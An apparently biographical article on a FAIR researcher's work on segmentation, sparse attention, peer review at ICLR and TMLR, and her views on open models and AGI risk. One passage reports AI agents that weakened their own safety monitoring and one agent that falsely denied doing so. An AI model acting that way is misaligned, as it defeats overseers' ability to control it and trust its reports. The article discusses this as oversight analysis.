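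Other researchers used the AutoAscend recordings. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) describes an extended recording format that stores the bot's current strategy with each key press, so that an agent can learn goals as well as individual moves.

### Segmentation without hand-drawn masks

Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. Segmentation models are usually trained on masks, which are expensive because people have to outline every object by hand. The CVPR paper *Distilling Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Weakly-Supervised Few-Shot Classification & Segmentation* (Kang, Koniusz and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to train without masks.

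Their task was a form of few-shot learning. Given an example image, say of a sheep, the system must decide whether a second image contains a sheep and, if so, mark its pixels. The test categories differ from the training categories, so the system cannot simply memorise what a sheep looks like. Earlier methods needed masks for the training images and the example, but Kang and colleagues used only the name of the category.

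They obtained substitute masks from DINO, an existing network that had learned from unlabelled images. DINO divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each one, plus a "class token" that summarises the whole image. Its attention mechanism compares these vectors in six parallel "heads". The method takes the class token of the example image and measures its similarity to every patch of both images:

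Pᵢ = average over the heads of cos(kᵢ, q)

Here q is the vector the last attention layer computes from the example's class token, kᵢ is the vector it computes from patch i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The mask consists of the pixels where P is above −0.1. If the second image is labeled as not containing the category, its mask is empty.

Kang and colleagues left DINO unchanged and trained a small additional network of about 400,000 weights to reproduce the masks from DINO's patch comparisons and to predict whether the category was present. The title refers to distillation because the training targets came from the system itself.

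On Pascal-5ⁱ, a benchmark with 20 categories, they measured the overlap between predicted and true masks as a percentage of the area the two cover together. With one example of one category, the system scored 33.2%, compared with 16.0% for the same network without the substitute masks and 19.1% for DINO's masks without further training. The additional network therefore produced more accurate masks than the DINO masks it was trained on. Its accuracy in deciding whether the category was present rose only slightly, from 78.3% to 79.9%.

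Hand-drawn masks still gave far better results. With them for all training images and for the example, the system scored 55.5%. Using hand-drawn masks for only 5% of the training images, and training a small network on them to clean up the substitute masks, raised the score from 33.2% to 44.1%. On COCO-20ⁱ, a harder benchmark with 80 categories, the system scored 19.6% without hand-drawn masks and 38.3% with them.

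The choice of DINO mattered. When Kang and colleagues made the masks with a similar network that had learned from category labels, the masks were full of scattered noise and the score dropped to 6.9%. DINO had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. The test categories were new to the small network, but DINO had probably seen many of the same kinds of object, without their names. The method might therefore do worse on images unlike those in ImageNet, such as medical scans.

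### Sparse attention for long inputs

In 2025 Murray published again with Hervé Jégou, her co-author on image search a decade earlier. Their paper, *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (Mazaré, Szilvasy et al., 2025), applied techniques from image search to language models, treating a model's memory of a long text as a database to search. All seven authors worked at FAIR.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token already in the text it stores two vectors, a key k and a value v. To produce the next token it computes a query vector q, compares q with every stored key and takes a weighted average of the values:

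output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The formula leaves out a constant scaling factor. The model repeats this for every attention head in every layer. In Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, each token takes up 128 kibibytes of this storage, about 10,000 times as much as the token itself. A text of 500,000 tokens therefore needs about 65 gigabytes. The graphics processor has to read all of it again for each new token, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

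Most of that reading is wasted, because in most heads a few hundred keys receive nearly all the weight. Search engines for images and documents avoid similar waste by sorting vectors into buckets in advance. K-means, the standard sorting method, places each vector in the bucket with the nearest centre. A search then checks only the buckets whose centres are closest to the query.

Mazaré and colleagues found two reasons why this works badly in a language model. First, keys and queries come from separate computations and lie in different regions of space, so the centre nearest to a query is a poor guide to the keys relevant to it. In one head they examined, some buckets received up to 10% of all queries. Second, Llama rotates each vector by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text, which scatters keys with similar content across different buckets.

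Their method, SAAP, sorts the keys into 1,024 buckets before the rotation. It chooses buckets for a query with a small neural network, which learns to predict how the query's attention is distributed. If 70% of a query's weight falls on keys in one bucket and 30% on keys in another, those are the target values. The training loss is

L = KL(f(Q), AH)

where f(Q) holds the network's predictions, A holds the true attention weights and H records which key is in which bucket. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference between distributions that Murray had used for saliency maps. Training takes about 25 minutes per head on one graphics processor, but only once, and the language model itself needs no retraining.

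When generating text, the model attends to every key in the 32 most promising buckets. It also always attends to the first token, which receives unusually high attention in any text, and to the latest 2,047 tokens. The first layer still attends to every token because its attention is spread too evenly for this shortcut.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the "needle" tests, the model has to find a short text hidden in a long one. In the lookup test, it has to find the value for a given key in a long list.

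| Method | Needle, up to 128,000 tokens | Needle, 128,000–500,000 tokens | Lookup | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| K-means after rotation | 95.5 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 25.4 |
| K-means before rotation | 100 | 98.7 | 4.4 | 29.6 |
| SAAP | 100 | 100 | 7.4 | 29.7 |
| First and latest tokens only | 9.1 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 11.6 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary k-means came from sorting the keys before the rotation. The query network added little to the scores at this setting. SAAP matched full attention on most tasks but lost about two thirds of its score on lookup, where many entries look alike and only one is right.

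On a text of 171,000 tokens, SAAP read 4.4% of the keys and computed attention for one head in 18 microseconds, compared with 50 for FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised version of full attention. The arithmetic fell about twentyfold, but overheads offset much of the possible gain. The timings cover only attention, not the whole process of generating a token, and SAAP does not speed up the model's first pass through the input.

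The savings also depend on the text. Mazaré and colleagues trained the query network on books, and SAAP read less than 4% of the keys for questions about ordinary prose, but 48% on a mathematics task with long lists of numbers. A rival method, RetrievalAttention, did slightly better on lookup in a comparison on another version of Llama 3, but it takes several minutes to index each new text of 100,000 tokens, compared with a few seconds for SAAP.

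Developers have since moved towards building selective reading into the model during training. Park and Hwu (2026), in *AttentionIndex*, name DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 as production models that do this. In such models, a lightweight component picks the keys, but it still must score every key, which takes more than half of the initial processing time at a million tokens. To reduce this work, Park and Hwu group the component's keys by similarity and search only some groups, which is the same basic idea as in SAAP. *Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) cites SAAP as an example of adding a separate search structure to an existing model.

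The SAAP paper, from February 2025, is the latest of the 26 publications by Murray that CSAuthors lists.

### FAIR's reorganisation and Murray's present post

Two months after that paper, Pineau announced her departure from Meta without naming a successor. Rob Fergus, who co-founded FAIR in 2013, returned from Google DeepMind in May 2025 to direct the laboratory, according to LabIndex, an online directory of AI companies. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* gives Fergus's title as "Director of AI Research", the same as Murray's, although he ran the whole laboratory.

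Meta's priorities were changing too. In April 2025 it had released Llama 4, a family of language models that was widely seen as a flop, Fortune (2025) reported in June. On June 30 Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Yann LeCun, who had helped found FAIR, remained its chief scientist but now reported to Wang, according to Wagner (2025).

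In August Meta divided the new organisation into four teams. Wang led one, TBD Lab, which took charge of the main language models. FAIR was another and kept its long-term research. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organisation, including posts at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. According to LabIndex, LeCun left in November for a new company, AMI Labs. The initials AMI match "advanced machine intelligence", FAIR's name for its long-term goal.

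FAIR survived these changes but had less influence over Meta's main models. In May 2026 Meta still described it as the team working towards advanced machine intelligence, and now said its purpose was to speed up the company's future products. The following month Meta appointed Dawn Song vice-president of AI research. Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Song wanted agents to be "economically valuable" and considered many benchmarks irrelevant.

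Murray's place in the new structure is less certain. The last datable descriptions of her as a director at Meta are from 2024, in the heise online interview and the Five Islands AI Conference biography. The SAAP paper confirms that she was at FAIR in February 2025 but gives no job title. TWIML and The Org still listed her as a director in 2026, but on undated pages that may not have been updated since the reorganisation. TMLR, the journal she co-edits, listed her affiliation as Meta AI in June 2026, and its site still listed Meta in September. She was therefore very probably still at the company then, and may well have remained a director, but no dated source from after the reorganisation confirms the title.

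## Editorial service and public statements on open research and risk

Murray has also helped to decide which papers conferences accept. TWIML lists Murray as an area chair for ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) in 2018 and 2019, and for the computer vision conferences ICCV in 2019, ECCV in 2020 and CVPR in 2020 and 2022. An area chair finds reviewers for a batch of submitted papers, moderates the discussion and recommends whether to accept each paper. Murray was a programme chair for ICLR 2021, responsible for the selection as a whole.

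### Selecting the papers for ICLR 2021

Murray shared the post with Alice Oh of KAIST, a South Korean university, and Ivan Titov of the universities of Edinburgh and Amsterdam. Katja Hofmann of Microsoft was senior programme chair, according to ICLR. The conference received 2,997 papers and accepted 860, or 28.7%, as Yuan (2021) reported in *ICLR 2021 Announces List of Accepted Papers*. Authors had to submit by October 2, 2020, the month Murray started at Meta, and received decisions on January 14.

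The four programme chairs could not judge 3,000 papers themselves in that time, so they mainly organised others to do it. According to ICLR's guide for area chairs, the public could comment on any paper in the first week after the reviews came out, but only under their own names. In the second week only the authors, reviewers and area chairs could comment, and then the reviewers and area chairs had six days to confer in private. The organisers narrowed the discussion because they expected a smaller group to reach a decision more easily, and because authors at earlier conferences had felt obliged to answer comments for months. The area chairs then wrote their recommendations and spent a week in December going over them with the programme chairs.

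ICLR adopted a code of ethics that year. Reviewers could flag a paper, the area chair would collect the facts, and the conference could pass the case to an ethics committee. The committee's six members included the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and Margaret Mitchell, who was then at Google.

The job has since become much bigger. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for that year's conference, more than six times as many as in 2021, and needed 18,054 reviewers.

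### Correctness over significance at TMLR

Editing Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) involves the same kind of work year-round, with no conference deadline. The journal opened in March 2022. According to TMLR's news page, Murray replaced Raia Hadsell, one of its founding editors-in-chief, on January 12, 2024. Murray is now one of five editors-in-chief, who assign papers to action editors, rule on ethics and misconduct cases, and approve some awards. The action editors decide which papers to accept.

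TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* reduces that decision to whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the paper's claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. If both answers are yes, the editor should accept the paper even if its contribution is modest. A careful study showing that a popular method brings little benefit could therefore be accepted, but a claimed breakthrough would still need convincing evidence.

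The argument for this rule is that judgements of significance are subjective, and that a topic outside the mainstream may prove important later. The drawback is that readers can learn little from acceptance about which papers matter most. TMLR compensates with awards called certifications. A "featured" paper would probably earn a talk at a leading conference. The "outstanding" certification, equivalent to a best-paper award, can come a year or more after publication, once the editors have seen what effect the work had.

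Authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, but the public can read the paper, the reviews and the discussion. Each review stays hidden from the public and the other reviewers until all reviews have been submitted, so that reviewers form their opinions independently. A rejected paper remains online with its reviews, and its authors can choose whether to be named.

TMLR does not take expanded versions of conference papers, such as Murray's 2013 journal article on the saliency model. It also expects authors whose work could do harm to describe the risks and how to reduce them. Murray's 2018 paper on recognising people across cameras does not discuss misuse and would probably need such a statement.

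The journal grew quickly in Murray's first year as an editor. The figures below come from the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024), which Murray co-wrote.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 550 | 908 |
| Submissions per month | about 100 | about 150 |
| Action editors | 202 | 418 |
| Reviewers | 2,098 | 2,026 |
| Acceptance rate, all submissions | 50% | 51% |
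| Acceptance rate, without withdrawn and desk-rejected papers | 66% | 69% |
| Median time to decision, short papers | 91 days | 97 days |

Submissions to TMLR rose by half while the number of reviewers fell slightly, and action editors often complained that responsive reviewers were hard to find. The median wait of 97 days was still shorter than the 126 days at NeurIPS, a leading conference, in 2024. It was only a week shorter than the 104 days at ICLR 2021, although TMLR's authors can submit without waiting for a deadline.

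In an outside analysis, *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Zachary Robertson collected the dates of 4,865 decisions. The journal aims to decide within five weeks of the third review, but 82.5% of papers took longer, and the median was 45 days. Papers that waited longer were only slightly more likely to be rejected, so hard cases do not seem to explain the delay. The median had been about the same since 2023, before Murray joined.

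The annual report also contains a policy on language models, which the editors wrote after a few suspicious cases, none confirmed. Authors and reviewers may use the models as tools but are responsible for everything they submit, and a model cannot be an author. Like the rest of TMLR's rules, the policy is a collective position and not evidence of Murray's personal views.

### Open research and Meta's models

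Murray spoke about open research and the risks of AI at a symposium on open-source AI in Berlin on June 26, 2024. Meta and FAIR organised the symposium, according to the Lamarr Institute's event notice, *Open Innovation*. heise online interviewed Murray there and published the interview in German and later in an English translation, so the English wording may not be exactly Murray's.

Asked why Meta shared its AI, Murray said on the company's behalf that its products exist for people to express themselves, and that users who experiment with AI will find uses for it that Meta would not find alone. She also said that even a company of Meta's size has limited resources, and that the field advances faster when outside researchers can contribute. She added that openness is easier in AI than in the laboratory sciences because code is easy to share. heise online's report on the event, *Meta invites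 to AI Day*, also includes the arguments that open models improve security and competition, but does not attribute them to Murray.

Releasing a dataset lets other researchers build on it, but its creators then have little control over how it is used. Murray's own datasets illustrate both points. Others built on the NetHack recordings, as Murray's argument would predict. LAION also built on AVA, but used its contest votes in a way that the votes do not really support.

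That loss of control matters more for the weights of a powerful model. A company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies or stop people from training away the safeguards.

Meta's recent releases show which models the company is now willing to make open. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model in its Muse family that can run on one computer. *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) puts "open source" in quotation marks. On October 15 Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. It has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time, and needs two high-end Mac Studio computers to run at home.

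Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives reasons similar to Murray's for releasing the model's weights. Meta wants "everyone to have access to the best models" and argues that open weights help safety research across the field. But three days earlier, in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), Meta had presented those two models as its most capable. It almost certainly had not released their weights by the time it announced Muse Spark Open, because otherwise the claim in that announcement's title would have been false.

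Meta released the model under a licence with limited commercial terms. Many developers can use it for free, but the licence is narrower than open source in the usual sense, which permits any use. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and found that it met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report when it put the weights online.

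In 2024 Murray told heise online that Meta would keep an open approach in everything it did, including its work on agents. Two years later the company was still releasing strong models but withholding its strongest. Murray's argument about a worldwide community of researchers applies well to FAIR's papers, code and datasets. It is less helpful in deciding whether a company should release the weights of its most capable model, because it does not address misuse.

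### Scale and new problems

Murray told heise online that generative AI was much older than the excitement about it. Most of the technology behind ChatGPT had existed for some time before OpenAI released it in 2022. The difference came from more computing power, more data and larger models, which had abilities that nobody had seen in smaller ones. Murray was surprised by how much a system could do with existing data, and began to take scale more seriously. Meta was acting on the same lesson, and Murray said it was building a cluster with hundreds of thousands of the latest graphics processors for research and products.

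But Murray also thought the limits of this approach were becoming clear. Language models are statistical, so they work reliably only if their training data represent the full range of situations in which people will use them, which is hard to achieve. People need less data because they have a model of how the world works and can use it to reason about new kinds of problems. Murray regarded this ability as the core of intelligence and did not think the models of the time had it. Murray was more cautious about how much they could still improve, and was unwilling to assume that more data had stopped helping.

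Other speakers in Berlin had similar doubts. Georg Rehm of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence did not believe that large language models were the right route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel agreed that AGI would take much more research and that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

The claim about new problems no longer describes what AI can do. AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In December Anthropic published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. One of the company's models had found the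 argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The model could not have remembered the solution, because nobody had one. Murray was speaking about the models of 2024 and may have been right about them, but the limit was not permanent, at least in mathematics. A correct proof does not show whether the newer systems reason from a model of the world, as Murray expected they would need to.

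### Human oversight and the user's intent

Murray concluded that because language models are unreliable, people have to stay involved where a mistake is unacceptable, as in loan decisions or in the courts.

This is sensible advice, but much depends on what those people can see. In Murray's own research, changes too small to notice could fool the network that Murray and Gordo had trained to rate photographs, and a person checking a photograph and its score would have seen nothing wrong. Human oversight of a loan or a criminal sentence likewise requires more than approving the system's answer. The person needs access to the evidence, enough time to weigh it and the authority to decide differently.

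Murray's main worry was that an agent with powerful tools might misunderstand what its user wanted, and Murray called this probably the most important thing to get right. Murray described an agent as a system that decides for itself how to solve a problem and which tools to use, instead of only replying to questions. For instance, an agent asked who was Germany's chancellor last year might check a calendar and then use a search engine. Murray would not say when Meta's agents would be ready.

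Agents have since become central to Meta's products, and Meta describes the Muse Wonder models as built for personal and professional tasks of this kind. Events at OpenAI have borne out Murray's concern. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

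The false denial may point to a problem beyond misunderstanding, since an agent may understand an instruction correctly and still disobey it or conceal what it did. Better knowledge of the user's intent would not prevent such behavior. Murray's fuller statement covers this problem, since Murray also said that nobody should give agents powerful tools without being sure the agents will use them as people want.

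### Whether it is too early to prepare for AGI

heise online also asked whether robots would take over the world. Murray rejected the idea firmly and said that this would not be a leading concern even once AGI existed. The reason was practical. How dangerous a system is depends on how it works, what it learns from and what hardware it needs, and nobody knew how to build AGI. Murray thought that researchers should consider the risks in general terms but be realistic about how far that could take them.

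There is a good case for this position. Engineers make a machine safe by studying how it fails, which is difficult before anyone has a design. Precautions against an imagined system may not suit the one people eventually build, and they take time and money from existing problems. Murray could be specific about the risk from agents because researchers were already building them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had answered this kind of argument five years earlier in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that when to start worrying about a danger depends on how long preparation will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until the forty-ninth year to start work. The same reasoning applies when the date is uncertain, because preparation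 could take longer than the time left.

The two positions are partly compatible. Murray is right that some safeguards have to wait for a design, but others can be developed without one, such as methods for testing what a system can do, or laws on who may deploy it and who is liable for any damage. These also tend to take years, so Russell's point about lead time applies most to them.

Murray's definition of AGI further weakens the case for waiting. Murray told heise online that the term was vague, and took it to mean agents that solve very new problems fairly independently and use tools in new ways. By that definition, AGI is a more capable version of the agents Meta was already developing. The danger Murray put first, an agent with powerful tools that does not do what people want, would grow with the agent's abilities. Russell's book is largely about that danger. Working on the danger in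 present-day agents therefore also helps prepare for AGI, even if nobody can yet describe the finished system.
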